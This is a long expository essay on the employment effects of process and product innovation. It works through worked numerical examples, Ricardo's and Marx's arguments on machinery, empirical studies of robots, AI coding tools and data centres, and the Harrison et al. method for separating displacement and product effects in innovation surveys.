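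Trade may explain some of the disagreement between the two French studies, but they also measured different things. One measured robots, which are designed to replace workers in particular tasks, and the other measured industrial equipment in general, which includes machines that mainly let a factory produce more. Acemoglu and colleagues also followed only firms that were active throughout the five years they studied, so they would have missed jobs at new firms. In both studies, competitors lost jobs when a firm automated. If many of those competitors are abroad, automation could increase employment in France while leaving world employment unchanged or lower.

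### Savings that buyers never see

Hötte and colleagues note that weak competition can prevent firms from passing on productivity gains. How much this matters depends on the firm's profit margin and on how demand changes with price.

Suppose the firm that charges €10 is a monopolist with a straight-line demand curve. It maximizes profit by passing on to buyers half of every euro it saves. If a unit costs €8 to make and the new method saves 20% of all inputs, the price falls by 80 cents, sales rise by 40% and the firm ends up with 112 workers. If a unit costs only €5, the price falls by 50 cents, sales rise by 10% and the firm ends up with 88 workers. A monopolist can keep a wide margin only when its buyers do not respond strongly to price, and in that case a lower price does not save many jobs. If η were the same at every price, the monopolist would set its price at a fixed multiple of cost,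 so a 20% fall in cost would lower the price by 20%.

Buyers and owners seem to share the saving. Aghion and colleagues found both lower prices and higher profits after firms invested. Acemoglu and colleagues found that robot adopters lowered their export prices by between 1% and 5.7%, depending on how much weight large firms received, though the 1% estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Lower prices also make displacement harder to detect in company surveys, because a firm's staff numbers include the jobs saved by its extra sales.

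There is little sign that workers receive part of the saving as higher pay, which would leave less for price cuts but give them more to spend. In the French robot study, hourly wages rose by only about 0.1% for each 1% rise in output per worker, compared with about 0.35% in earlier research on other productivity gains, such as those that follow a patent. Aghion and colleagues and the Spanish researchers found no change in average wages.

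Savings that owners keep may still create jobs when they spend the money elsewhere, but this effect is easy to overestimate. In the bottom row of the first table, the firm passes on half of its saving and loses six workers. If it broke even before, it now makes a weekly profit of €1,171. If spending elsewhere supported one job per €100, as sales did at the original firm, that profit would seem to support nearly 12 jobs, about twice as many as the firm lost.

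But buyers now spend €541 more on the firm's product, so they have €541 less for other things. The firm also pays its workers and suppliers €630 less than before. Together these amounts equal the new profit of €1,171. If everyone spends all their income, spending in the rest of the economy does not change in the first round.

The total is the same with full pass-through. When η is 0.5, buyers save €1,056 a week, which they can spend in restaurants, but workers and suppliers have lost the same amount. Malthus and Sismondi raised this concern about machinery. The economy still gains, because the people and materials no longer needed can be used to make more than before. But employing those people requires extra spending, which could, for example, come from firms that invest in new capacity or be encouraged by a central bank that cuts interest rates when demand is weak.

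The effect on jobs also depends on who receives the gains. Hötte and colleagues point out that income groups differ in how much of their income they spend and on what. If the owners in the example saved a quarter of their profit and nobody borrowed it to invest, spending elsewhere would fall by nearly €300 a week, or about three jobs at the original rate.

### When output cannot rise

Even when customers are willing to buy more, a firm may be unable to produce much more if the new method speeds up only one stage of the work. Two recent studies of software development measure how much a gain at one stage increases overall output. Both look at AI coding tools, including agents that can write and change code with little supervision.

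Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted the tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests (sets of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check). But the number of tasks they completed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. As far as the researchers could tell, the tasks had not become larger either.

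The delay came from code review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in the firms' total staff, but their estimate for engineers alone is compatible with a fall of up to 13.8%.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, saved 180% more changes to their code and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more finished versions of their software.

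Demirer and colleagues estimate from this pattern that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI output and the human work that follows it is about 0.25, which means more code is a poor substitute for more checking. In a simple two-stage case where code and human review start with equal weight, doubling the code at this σ raises finished output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, unless people also reviewed more or reviewed faster.

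A bottleneck of this kind weakens the compensation effect because output grows less. It also limits displacement, because if reviewing takes as long as before or longer, the labour needed for a finished program falls much less than the labour needed to write the code. That fits the small employment effects that Chen and Stratton found. People who specialise in the faster stage are more at risk of displacement, since the firm may need fewer of them even while it is short of reviewers.

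The size of the bottleneck may change quickly. The GitHub data on the newer tools end in December 2025, and Demirer and colleagues say the bottleneck could ease if AI produces code that needs less review or takes over more of the later stages. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where releases may follow a different pattern.

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and had grown sharply in two of them. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse than earlier ones, or people may need more time to discover them.

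## Jobs in making and running the new machines

AI coding tools increase the need for programmers who review AI-written code. Other people build the tools and the computers that run them. Premise 4 of the argument against process innovation, that no jobs arise elsewhere, is therefore false if taken literally, because somebody has to make every machine and keep it running. The important question is whether these jobs can be as numerous as the ones the machine replaces.

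### Running the machines

Some of the new work is in the firm that adopts the technology. Hötte and colleagues give the example of office computers, which created work in programming, maintenance and data management. If a packing machine takes over the work of three people and needs one full-time technician, the net loss is two jobs, whoever employs the technician.

People who did the old work sometimes get the new jobs. In *Adjusting to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018) studied German workers between 1994 and 2014 and found that robots did not raise the risk of displacement for people already working in manufacturing. These workers stayed with their employers, and many switched to another occupation. But robots reduced the number of manufacturing jobs, so firms must have hired fewer newcomers.

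Of the 79 studies in Hötte and colleagues' review that looked for jobs directly linked to a new technology, 64 found some, including nine of the ten studies of robots. However, the review counted a study as supportive if employment rose for just one group of workers, so the same study could also have found larger losses for another group. The robot studies also provided no evidence on whether robots complement the people who work with them. Hötte and colleagues infer that the new jobs most likely came from making and maintaining robots, but the studies did not show this.

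### Ricardo changes his mind

The idea that making machines creates jobs for the workers they displace goes back at least to the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say. In *A Treatise on Political Economy*, first published in 1803, Say wrote that building machines takes considerable labour, "which gives occupation to the hands they throw out of employ". When a city replaces its water-carriers with pipes, for instance, it needs carpenters, masons, smiths and pavers.

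Most of that work ends once the pipes are in the ground, and water-carriers are not trained as masons. Say listed machine-building among the circumstances that reduce the immediate harm to workers, but he expected the lasting jobs to come from cheaper goods and larger output. In printing, he reckoned, one printer did the work of 200 copyists, yet before long there were more printers than there had ever been copyists, as well as type-founders, papermakers and bookbinders. By his figures, output must have grown more than 200-fold.

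The English economist David Ricardo had also believed that machinery would leave the demand for labour unchanged, because the capital that had employed the displaced workers would employ the same number to make something else. He withdrew this opinion in 1821, in a chapter called "On Machinery" that he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

His example is a capitalist who produces food and other necessities, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on wages. In a normal year his workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine. All of them still have work that year, but he ends it with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of goods. After he takes his usual £2,000 profit, he has £5,500 left for the next year's wages.

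The capitalist is as rich as before, so he has no reason to avoid the machine. Building it did not cause unemployment, but now that it is finished, he can employ only 42% of his workers at the old wage.

The example depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that wages can come only from goods the capitalist already has in stock, whereas a modern employer can borrow. The second is that output falls by half, whereas in cotton and steel it grew enormously. Ricardo accepted that all classes would gain if a machine raised output enough. He wrote that he had imagined a sudden discovery to make the principle clear, but that real discoveries are gradual and mostly affect how people invest new savings.

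He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home. A machine used at home at least needs people to work it, and "cannot be made but with the contribution of their labour".

### Marx's reply

Earlier in the same book, Ricardo made the main argument against relying on machine-making for jobs. Suppose a machine does the work of 100 men for a year and costs £5,000, the same as their wages. Fewer than 100 men can have built it at the same wage, because part of the price is the maker's profit. In Ricardo's example, 85 men build it for £4,250 in wages and the other £750 is profit. He concluded that machines are "always the produce of much less labour than that which they displace".

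Karl Marx quoted this passage with approval in *Theories of Surplus Value*, written in the early 1860s. He added that the machine-maker must also pay for raw materials and for wear on his own equipment, which leaves even less for wages. This point is weaker than it looks, because money spent on iron goes partly to miners and furnace workers, as money spent on coal did in the case of the hot blast. But some of the money goes to profit at every stage.

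Marx developed the reply in the first volume of *Capital* (1867), in the section *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*. In his example, a carpet manufacturer employs 100 people at £30 a year each, then dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 on machinery. That money has to cover the mechanics' wages, their materials and their employer's profit, so it supports fewer mechanics than it did carpet-makers. Marx also asks how employing mechanics, even in greater numbers, would compensate the carpet-makers who lost their jobs.

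Marx also argues that the work of making the machinery does not last. The manufacturer needs no new machinery until the old machinery wears out, so the mechanics can stay in work only if "one carpet manufacturer after another" replaces workers with machines. Marx does not say how long the machinery lasts. If it lasted ten years, its price would average £150 a year, enough for five jobs at £30 a year, compared with the 50 jobs lost.

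### A machine for $600,000

Modern figures give a similar result. Suppose a machine costs $600,000, lasts ten years and replaces two workers who each earn $50,000 a year. Ignoring interest and upkeep for now, the machine replaces 20 worker-years, which would have cost the factory $1 million. Suppose also that the machine's whole price eventually becomes wages at the machine-maker, its steel supplier and so on. At $50,000 a year, $600,000 pays for 12 worker-years, or an average of 1.2 jobs over the ten years, compared with the two jobs lost.

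The machine would have to cost $1 million to support two machine-making jobs a year, and at that price the factory would save nothing by buying it. Upkeep jobs count toward the same limit, because the factory has to pay for them too. A half-time technician at $25,000 a year would bring the total to 1.7 jobs but cut the factory's yearly saving from $40,000 to $15,000. Interest lowers the limit. If the factory borrows at 6% and pays for no upkeep, it breaks even at a price of about $736,000, which would support 1.5 machine-making jobs a year.

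These are averages over ten years, and the building work comes first. Suppose ten factories each buy one machine, one factory a year, and building a machine takes 12 people one year. Each machine starts work the year after the makers build it, and when it wears out, its owner orders another.

| Year | Machines at work | Machine-making jobs | Factory jobs lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 0 | +12 |
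| 4 | 3 | 12 | 6 | +6 |
| 7 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 11 onwards | 10 | 12 | 20 | −8 |

For the first six years, the machine-makers gain more jobs than the factories lose, so anyone who measured the effect in year 4 would conclude that the machines create jobs. By year 11, however, there is a lasting loss of eight jobs.

The table also shows an exception to Marx's claim that machine-makers need a constant supply of new customers. The ten original customers keep 12 people at work indefinitely, because one of them needs a replacement every year. If all ten had bought at once, the makers would have needed 120 people for one year and then none for the next nine years.

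### What can change the result

The limit of two jobs depends on the factory making the same amount as before, which Marx thought was rarely true. In his example, power looms make 400,000 yards of cloth where hand-weavers made 100,000, so they need four times as much yarn. He also noted that the English factory system had greatly increased the number of coal and metal miners. More work in supplying industries did not always benefit the people who did it. Marx blamed the growth of cotton spinning for the expansion of American slavery, from 697,000 enslaved people in 1790 to nearly four million in 1861.

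Machine-making jobs reduce how much output has to grow for total employment to recover. Suppose the factory employed ten people before it bought the machine and eight afterwards, and its only costs are wages and the machine. To employ ten again, it would have to make 25% more, using extra machines and workers in proportion. With the 1.2 machine-making jobs included, output has to grow by only 8.7% to bring total employment back to ten. The machine has cut unit cost by 8%. If the factory passes the whole saving on to buyers, total employment recovers when η, the price elasticity of demand, is 1, while the factory's own employment recovers only when η is about 2.7.

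Pay differences matter too, because the limit is on money, not on the number of workers. If the machine comes from a country where workers earn $20,000 a year, its $600,000 price could pay for 30 worker-years, more than the 20 it replaces. World employment would rise, but the country that imported the machine would lose two jobs and gain none. A country that exports machines gains the work of building them, while workers in the countries that buy them are displaced.

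The limit also does not hold if a firm buys the machine not only to lower its wage costs but for other benefits too. It might pay $1.2 million for the same machine because the machine makes fewer faulty parts, or because the firm cannot find staff. That price would cover 24 worker-years of labor.

Vivarelli writes that new machines most often replace obsolete ones, and that in this case there is no compensation at all. That is right if the factory would otherwise have spent the same $600,000 on a machine of the old type. If the old type cost $400,000, only the extra $200,000 is new business for machine-makers, and it pays for 0.4 jobs a year. But a firm that scraps its old machine early brings an order forward, and if firms keep doing this, machine-makers get more orders each year.

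Machine-makers can also automate their own work. Marx remarked that the idea of displaced workers finding jobs in machine-making dated from before engineering workshops used machines to make machines. If a better method halves both the price of the $600,000 machine and the labour needed to make it, each machine supports only 0.6 jobs a year. More factories will then want one, which helps the machine-makers but displaces more factory workers.

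Vivarelli reports that, with few exceptions, economists no longer argue that jobs in making machines compensate for the jobs that machines displace. In the example, machine-making jobs make up for 60% of the loss if output and wages stay the same. This supports their view if they mean that machine-making cannot offset the whole loss alone, but it does not justify leaving these jobs out of the count.

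### Evidence from robots

Before robots were common, Edler and Ribakova (1994), in *The Impact of Industrial Robots on the Level and Structure of Employment*, simulated their effect on employment in Germany from 1980 to 2000. They used a dynamic input–output model, which traces purchases between industries and includes the equipment that industries need to expand. The model can therefore count work in making robots as well as work that robots replace.

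They ran three simulations with different assumptions. The size of the effect on employment remained uncertain, but they thought it might well be negative overall. Less skilled occupations lost work in all three simulations, while more qualified ones might gain.

Later data give a better result for total employment. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, in *German Robots*, estimated that each robot reduced manufacturing employment by two jobs between 1994 and 2014. This came to about 275,000 jobs, or nearly 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment. Additional service jobs fully offset the loss.

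Robot-making is part of manufacturing, so it was not the source of those service jobs. Some of those jobs may still have involved running the new equipment, since the gains in the 2018 paper were in business services, which can include software and engineering firms. The research compared regions that were more and less exposed to robots, so it may have missed robot-making jobs in places that used few robots.

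There cannot have been very many jobs in making and running robots, because robots account for less than 0.30% of all spending on equipment (Benmelech and Zator, 2021, *Robots and Firm Investment*). Most firms buy other kinds of machines, to which evidence about robots may not apply.

### Replacing machines and adding machines

Dosi, Piva and colleagues (*Embodied and disembodied technological change*, 2019) looked at technology more broadly, using data on 19 European countries from 1998 to 2016. They divided industries into an upstream group, which supplies new technology, and a downstream group, which mostly buys it. The upstream group includes drugs and telecommunications as well as machinery, electronics and software, so it is wider than the machine-producing industries. Food, textiles, cars, shops and banks are downstream.

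For the downstream industries, they separated investment that replaces worn-out equipment from investment that adds capacity. They counted an industry's spending as replacement up to the amount of value its existing equipment had lost that year, and anything above that as expansion.

In the preferred estimate, 10% more replacement investment reduced downstream employment by about 0.6% a year later, while 10% more expansionary investment raised it by 0.05%. In a downstream industry of average size, with 184,000 employees, replacement would eliminate roughly 1,100 jobs and expansion would add 90. Upstream, 10% more spending on research and development raised employment by 0.1%. Only the loss from replacement was clearly significant.

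These figures hold each industry's value added constant, so they exclude jobs that come from selling more, whether the seller makes cloth or looms. They are therefore closer to a measure of displacement than of the final effect on employment, and are only weak evidence that replacing old machines is bad for jobs.

The result also depends on the statistical method. When Dosi and colleagues used a simpler method that also allows for permanent differences between industries, the job loss from 10% more replacement investment shrank to 0.03%, which they could not distinguish from zero. They prefer the other method because employment depends heavily on its level the year before, and the simpler method handles this poorly. The loss of value is an accounting figure, which tax rules can inflate.

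Evidence from firms is similar. Barbieri, Piva and Vivarelli (2016), in *The employment impact of different forms of innovation*, followed 265 innovative Italian firms from 1998 to 2010. Employment rose with a firm's total spending on innovation, but the link disappeared when they measured innovation by the technology built into new machinery. The gains came entirely from large firms and high-tech industries. This is consistent with technology creating more jobs where people develop it than where they install it. However, because the sample included only innovative firms, it cannot show what happened to their competitors.

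### Cheaper supplies for other industries

Jobs can also arise in the industries that buy what the machines produce. Marx describes how machine spinning made yarn so cheap and plentiful that hand-loom weavers could work full time and earn more. More people took up the trade until the power loom displaced the cotton weavers, whose number he put at 800,000. The sewing machine later displaced tailors and seamstresses, whose numbers had grown as cloth became cheaper.

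A 2018 study by David Autor and Anna Salomons, *Is Automation Labor-Displacing?*, found this pattern across industrial countries since the 1970s. It measured technical progress by total factor productivity, or output relative to all inputs combined. Hötte and colleagues cite its finding that hours worked fell in industries where productivity grew. But the study also found that employment grew in the industries that bought those industries' products, and that these gains, together with higher demand across the economy, made up for the losses.

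Because total factor productivity can rise for many reasons, the study does not isolate the effect of new machines. It does suggest that researchers who look for new jobs only among machine-makers may miss those created elsewhere. A cheaper input can lower costs for a range of customers, and can keep doing so after the machine-makers have finished their work. But like the weavers' jobs, these new jobs last only until somebody automates the next stage of production.

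### Data centres and chip plants

Data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, are a current example of new machines creating many jobs at first, most of which end once construction is finished. Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. In December 2024 its legislature's audit commission, JLARC, reported that a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet takes 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. Once it is running, it employs about 50 people full time.

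If the number of builders averages half its peak over 18 months, they put in about 1,100 worker-years, which would take the permanent staff more than 22 years. Electricians and pipefitters can move to the next site, so their jobs may last even if the number of data centres started each year stops growing, but they would lose work if it fell.

Chip plants need far more permanent staff. In March 2025 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said it would raise its total investment in its Arizona plants to $165 billion. It expected to support 40,000 construction jobs over four years and to create tens of thousands of jobs in chip-making and research. These are the company's own forecasts, and "support" may cover jobs that would have existed anyway. The permanent jobs are also more secure than the construction jobs, because existing data centres have to replace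 their chips every few years.

Much of the money spent on a data centre goes on chips and other equipment rather than the building. When an American company fills one with chips from Taiwan, the electricians' jobs are in the United States, but many of the jobs that depend on repeat orders are abroad.

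## How new products change employment

A new product can create jobs directly by giving people something more to buy, while a better process creates them only indirectly, for example by lowering the price so that people buy more.

The gain in jobs from a new product depends on whether people want it and what they would have bought otherwise. Some buyers would have chosen one of the firm's older products (cannibalisation), and others would have bought from a competitor. Peters (2004), in *Employment Effects of Different Innovation Activities*, adds that the new product may need more or less labour than the old one, and that making both together may save labour. A new product can also increase sales of an old one. For example, a company that brings out a better printer will probably sell more ink.

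### A firm with 100 workers

A firm employs 100 people and launches a product whose sales equal 40% of its old output. It also loses 15% of its old sales, so it now needs only 85 people for its old products. The number it needs for the new one depends on the relative labour requirement, β, which is the labour behind each euro of new sales divided by the labour behind each euro of old sales. Counted in workers,

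change in employment = 40 × β − 15

| β | Workers on old products | Workers on the new product | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 40 | +25 |
| 0.6 | 85 | 24 | +9 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 12 | −3 |

Total sales grow by 25% in every row, but the firm in the bottom row cuts jobs. Its employment would not change at a β of 0.375, which is the 15 percentage points of lost sales divided by the 40 points of new sales.

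Because β counts labour per euro, it also depends on price. *Innovation and Pricing Frictions* (Liu and Moreira, 2026) uses barcode data from American shops and finds that new products start out about 10–20% more expensive than others of their kind. If the firm's new product takes as much labour per unit as the old one but sells for 15% more, β is about 0.87 and the firm gains 20 jobs instead of 25. *Employment, Innovation, and Productivity* (Hall, Lotti and Mairesse, 2007) points out that researchers who have only sales data cannot tell how much of a low β comes from efficient production and how much from a high price.

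The sales figures in the example are realistic. *Does innovation stimulate employment?* (Harrison, Jaumandreu and colleagues, 2014) reports the following averages for manufacturers that launched new products between 1998 and 2000. The last column applies the break-even rule to these averages.

| Country | New-product sales, as % of 1998 sales | Change in old-product sales | Break-even β |
|---|---|---|---|
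| Spain | 39.4% | −13.7% | 0.35 |
| Germany | 34.5% | −17.0% | 0.49 |
| United Kingdom | 35.1% | −21.2% | 0.60 |
| France | 17.3% | −2.3% | 0.13 |

Harrison and colleagues warn that firms may launch new products because their old markets are already shrinking, so the third column does not necessarily show cannibalisation. If the firm in the example would have lost its 15% anyway, then at a β of 1 the new product created 40 jobs rather than 25.

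The error can also go in the opposite direction. Spanish manufacturers that did not innovate at all increased their sales by 21.7% in the same boom years. If the innovators' old products would have grown that fast without competition from the new ones, cannibalisation reduced their sales by about 35 points, and the new products raised total sales by only four. The true effect is probably between these extremes, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show where.

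### When the customers come from rivals

Of the 40 points of new sales in the example, 15 replace the firm's own old sales. Suppose another 10 come from competitors, whose products need as much labour per euro as the firm's old ones. The remaining 15 are market expansion.

| β | Innovating firm | Competitors | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +25 | −10 | +15 |
| 0.6 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 0.3 | −3 | −10 | −13 |

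In the middle row, the firm hires nine people but the industry as a whole loses one job. The break-even β rises from 0.375 to 0.625 because the new product has to make up for 25 points of lost sales. The example is slightly more pessimistic than the evidence, since Harrison and colleagues estimate that business stealing accounts for no more than a third of the net jobs that product innovators create.

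If competitors copy the product, the innovator loses some of its 40 points, but cheaper copies may bring in buyers who could not afford the original.

If households have a fixed amount to spend, the 15 points of market expansion in this industry come out of spending on restaurants, furniture and everything else. If those industries also need as much labour per euro as the firm's old products, they lose 15 jobs, which cancels the gain in the top row. Calvino and Virgillito (2016), in *The Innovation-Employment nexus*, accordingly describe new products as creating jobs by stimulating consumption. Total employment rises only if the product leads people to spend more of their income, sells abroad, leads firms to invest, or needs more labour per euro than the things people give up for it.

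### Products that replace older ones

Digital cameras replaced film cameras almost completely. A camera maker that switches to digital loses all its film sales. If the new cameras bring in the same revenue, the change in employment depends only on β, the labor needed per dollar of new sales relative to old. At a β of 0.6, 100 jobs become 60, and the firm would have to increase its sales by two thirds to keep everyone.

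The larger job losses were outside camera making. Film camera owners also bought film and paid laboratories to develop it, and digital cameras made most of the work of producing and developing film unnecessary. Kodak, which had built its business on film, filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Memory cards and editing software created some new work, but not necessarily in the same companies or towns.

Comparing a single camera maker's employment before and after it switches to digital can be misleading. Once competitors sell digital cameras, a firm that stays with film will lose its customers. If the firm would otherwise have closed, switching saved 60 jobs, even though it employed 40 fewer people afterward.

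Replacing all of a company's products does not always reduce employment. Calvino (2016), in *Technological Innovation and the Distribution of Employment Growth*, gives the example of Spanish fashion companies, which constantly replace nearly everything they sell. This year's coat probably takes about as much sewing as last year's, so β stays close to one. De Elejalde, Giuliodori and Stucchi (2013), in *Employment and innovation*, note that employment may not change when new products replace old ones and demand stays the same.

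### Cheaper versions

De Elejalde and colleagues write that a new product can also destroy jobs if its purpose is to reduce costs. For example, a company might employ 100 workers to make 1,000 kettles a week, which sell for €50 each. Its engineers design a kettle with fewer parts that takes 40% less labour to assemble, and the company replaces the old kettle with the new one, priced at €40.

To keep 100 people busy, the firm now has to sell 1,667 kettles. A 20% price cut will raise sales that far only if η, the price elasticity of demand, is about 2.3 or more. If the new kettle differs enough from the old one, a survey will record it as a product innovation, but it affects jobs in the same way as a labour-saving process.

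Even if the company keeps both models on sale, each customer who switches to the cheaper kettle still reduces its sales by €10 and the labour it needs for that customer by 40%. The cheaper model adds jobs only when it sells to people who would not have paid €50 or would have bought another brand.

### New products that few people want

Most new products sell very little. Liu and Moreira's data cover about 1.8 million products sold between 2006 and 2022. Median revenue was about $1,600 a quarter, while the mean was $51,000, so a small number of successes brought in most of the money. Of the products that both appeared and disappeared during those years, 28% lasted less than a year. The data cover only some shops, so total sales were higher, but the missing shops would not easily explain the gap between the median and the mean.

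A firm that needs $200,000 of annual sales per worker would need about 31 products with median revenue to support one job. Designing and launching products also takes work, but a firm cannot keep paying for that work if the products do not sell. If buyers do not spend more, extra products mostly divide the same sales. The number of launches is therefore a poor guide to jobs. For example, new mobile apps multiplied after mid-2025, but total app use did not increase.

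### When the innovator charges too much

A new product can reduce employment even if people want it. Hall and colleagues describe a firm that has temporary market power because nobody else sells anything like its new product. The firm may maximise its profit by setting a price so high that output and jobs fall.

For instance, a firm with 100 workers sells 1,000 lamps at €10, and each lamp costs €8 to make. Competitors sell similar lamps, so the firm would lose 500 sales for each euro it added to the price, and it therefore stays at €10. It then replaces the lamp with a patented design that takes the same labour and costs the same to make. The new lamp would also sell 1,000 units at €10, but each extra euro would now reduce sales by only 100.

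The firm makes the most profit by charging €14. It sells 600 lamps, its profit rises from €2,000 to €3,600, and it needs 60 workers. It would keep all 100 workers only if the design were attractive enough that 1,800 people wanted the lamp at the old price. The firm would then charge €18 and sell 1,000 lamps.

The example works only if the firm withdraws the old lamp, since people who refuse to pay €14 might otherwise keep buying it. Some of those people will turn to competitors, who may hire to serve them. Business stealing then works in the competitors' favour, and the industry as a whole loses fewer jobs than the innovator does.

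Liu and Moreira offer an explanation other than such market power for the high starting prices in American shops. Firms seldom make lasting increases in a product's price once it is on sale, so they start high to allow for later inflation. When import tariffs raised firms' costs, the prices of their existing products did not detectably change, but they charged more for their next new products. In Liu and Moreira's model, banning high starting prices sharply reduces innovation because it makes new products less profitable. High prices may therefore reduce the sales of each new product while increasing the number of products that firms launch.

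In practice, output does not usually seem to fall. Smolny (1998), in *Innovations, Prices and Employment*, found that output and employment grew more in innovative West German manufacturers than in others. Hall and colleagues found that new products accounted for about half of employment growth in Italian manufacturers from 1995 to 2003, after subtracting lost sales of old products. These are averages, so some firms may still have behaved like the lamp maker.

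### Does it matter how new the product is?

Some new products are new to the whole market, while others are new only to the firm that launches them because a competitor already sells something similar. Peters gives reasons to expect that either kind could create more jobs than the other. Few people own a product that is new to the market, so demand for it has more room to grow. But its maker has a temporary monopoly and may charge a higher price, and the product is more likely to fail.

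Peters's data on 1,319 German manufacturers from 1998 to 2000 suggest a β of about 0.88 for products new to the market and 1.04 for imitations. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two figures were even closer among 849 service firms. But the estimates are imprecise. The true β for manufacturers' products new to the market could plausibly lie between about 0.4 and 1.4, so the result does not rule out a large difference in either direction.

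A similar β means only that each euro of sales supports a similar number of jobs, but imitations brought in more sales. New products added 16.4 percentage points to manufacturers' employment growth, not counting the 8.8 points lost through lower sales of old products. Imitations accounted for 10.8 of the 16.4 points, partly because more firms had launched them.

In Calvino's study of 6,561 Spanish manufacturers between 2004 and 2012, employment grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster in firms with products new to the market than in other firms. The gain came from goods, and new services made no measurable difference. This is good evidence that products new to the market go with job growth. It does not show that they create more jobs than imitations, because the other firms included those that had launched nothing as well as those that had launched imitations, so it does not contradict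 Peters.

In an earlier German study, which Peters discusses, Falk (1999) found that firms with products new to the market expected to take on staff, while imitation made no significant difference. Falk had data only on expected employment changes, not actual ones.

In a later study of nine European countries, *Employment Impacts of Market Novelty Sales*, Falk and Hagsten (2017) found that manufacturing industries used more labour relative to materials when products new to the market made up more of their sales. The link was strongest among small firms and absent in services. This ratio could rise if an industry used fewer materials without hiring anyone.

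A product's novelty may matter more for employment in the industry than at the firm that launches it. An imitation enters a market that other firms already serve, so it is likely to take more of its sales from competitors than a novel product does. A novel product and an imitation with the same β could therefore create the same number of jobs at the firms that launch them, while the imitation creates fewer across the industry.

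## Measuring the two effects separately in company surveys

A firm that launches a new product has often changed its methods as well, and its sales may be rising or falling for other reasons. Staff numbers alone therefore do not show how many jobs each kind of innovation added or removed. Harrison and colleagues developed a model that uses firms' answers to official innovation surveys to separate the two effects, and other researchers have since applied it to dozens of countries.

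The original data cover about 20,000 manufacturing and service firms in France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. Each firm reported its sales and number of employees in 1998 and 2000, and whether it had introduced new products or processes in that period. In all four countries, employment grew faster at manufacturers that had changed only their processes than at manufacturers that had not innovated at all. The respective growth rates were 7.5% and 7.0% in France, 6.0% and 2.4% in Germany, 16.2% and 12.6% in Spain, and 8.0% and 5.4% in the United Kingdom. These raw figures suggest that better methods create jobs, but do not establish it.

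But the process innovators' sales had also grown faster, so these figures do not show whether the new methods saved labour. Researchers have to compare employment with output to find the displacement effect. In firms with new products, they have to make this comparison separately for old and new products.

This is possible because the survey also asked firms with new products what share of their sales in 2000 came from products launched since 1998. Suppose a firm's sales rose from €10 million in 1998 to €12.5 million in 2000, and it reports a share of 32%. New products then brought in €4 million in 2000 and old ones €8.5 million. Relative to total sales in 1998, new products added 40%, while sales of old products fell by 15%. Without the share, a researcher would know only that sales grew by 25%, which could also happen at a firm that just sold more of its existing products.

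### The equation

These are the sales figures of the firm with 100 workers whose employment changed by 40 × β − 15. That calculation left out any change in the labour needed for the old products. Harrison and colleagues add it:

l = α0 + α1·d + g1 + β·g2 + ε

- l is the percentage growth in the firm's employment over the two years.
- g1 is the growth in sales of old products, minus the rise in the industry's prices.
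- g2 is sales of new products in 2000 as a percentage of the firm's total sales in 1998.
- d is 1 if the firm changed its processes but launched no new product, and 0 otherwise.
- α0 is the change in the labour requirement of old products that happens even without a process innovation. It is normally negative, because firms gradually become more efficient.
- α1 is the additional change in firms with only a process innovation, which is the displacement effect.
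- β is the relative labour requirement of new products.
- ε covers everything else, such as an unexpected fall in efficiency.

The term g1 has no coefficient because Harrison and colleagues assume that, at a given efficiency, 1% more output takes 1% more workers. They can therefore move it to the left:

l − g1 = α0 + α1·d + β·g2 + ε

The left side is now employment growth minus growth in sales of old products. If a firm without innovations sells 10% more and employs 6% more people, the left side is −4, so the firm needs about 4% less labour for the same sales. Moving g1 to the left also avoids having to estimate a coefficient for it, which would be unreliable because an unexpected fall in efficiency affects a firm's output as well as its need for labour.

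The equation counts a process innovation only if the firm launched no new product. About half or more of the product innovators in manufacturing had also changed a process, but the survey did not record which products the new process was for. Harrison and colleagues assume that it was for the new products. If a carmaker launched an electric model and also automated the line for its petrol cars, α1 would not include the jobs lost on the petrol line. Harrison and colleagues also assume that wages and other input prices stay in roughly the same ratio. If firms replaced workers because wages rose faster than the price of machines, the equation would wrongly attribute the change to technology.

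### Why the sales figures need correcting

The number of workers a firm needs depends on how many units it makes, but g2 measures new products in euros. Two firms might each add 20% to their output with a new product and hire 20% more people to make it. If one charges its usual price and the other charges twice as much, they report new sales of 20% and 40% respectively. Comparing them would suggest that doubling new sales takes no extra workers, so the estimate of β would be too low. A simple regression does give low values for manufacturing, from 0.77 in France to 0.87 in Germany.

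Harrison and colleagues correct for this with an instrument, a variable that helps to predict a firm's sales of new products but is unrelated to how the prices of its new and old products differ. Their instrument is each firm's own rating, from zero to three, of how much its innovation had increased its range of products. Firms with higher ratings sold more new products. The rating should not depend on price, because a firm can widen its range with either cheaper or more expensive models.

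In effect, the researchers first predict each firm's new sales from its rating and then relate employment to the prediction, so a firm no longer has a high sales figure merely because it charges high prices. This raises β to about one in all four countries and changes the German estimate of α1 from −8.5 to −6.2.

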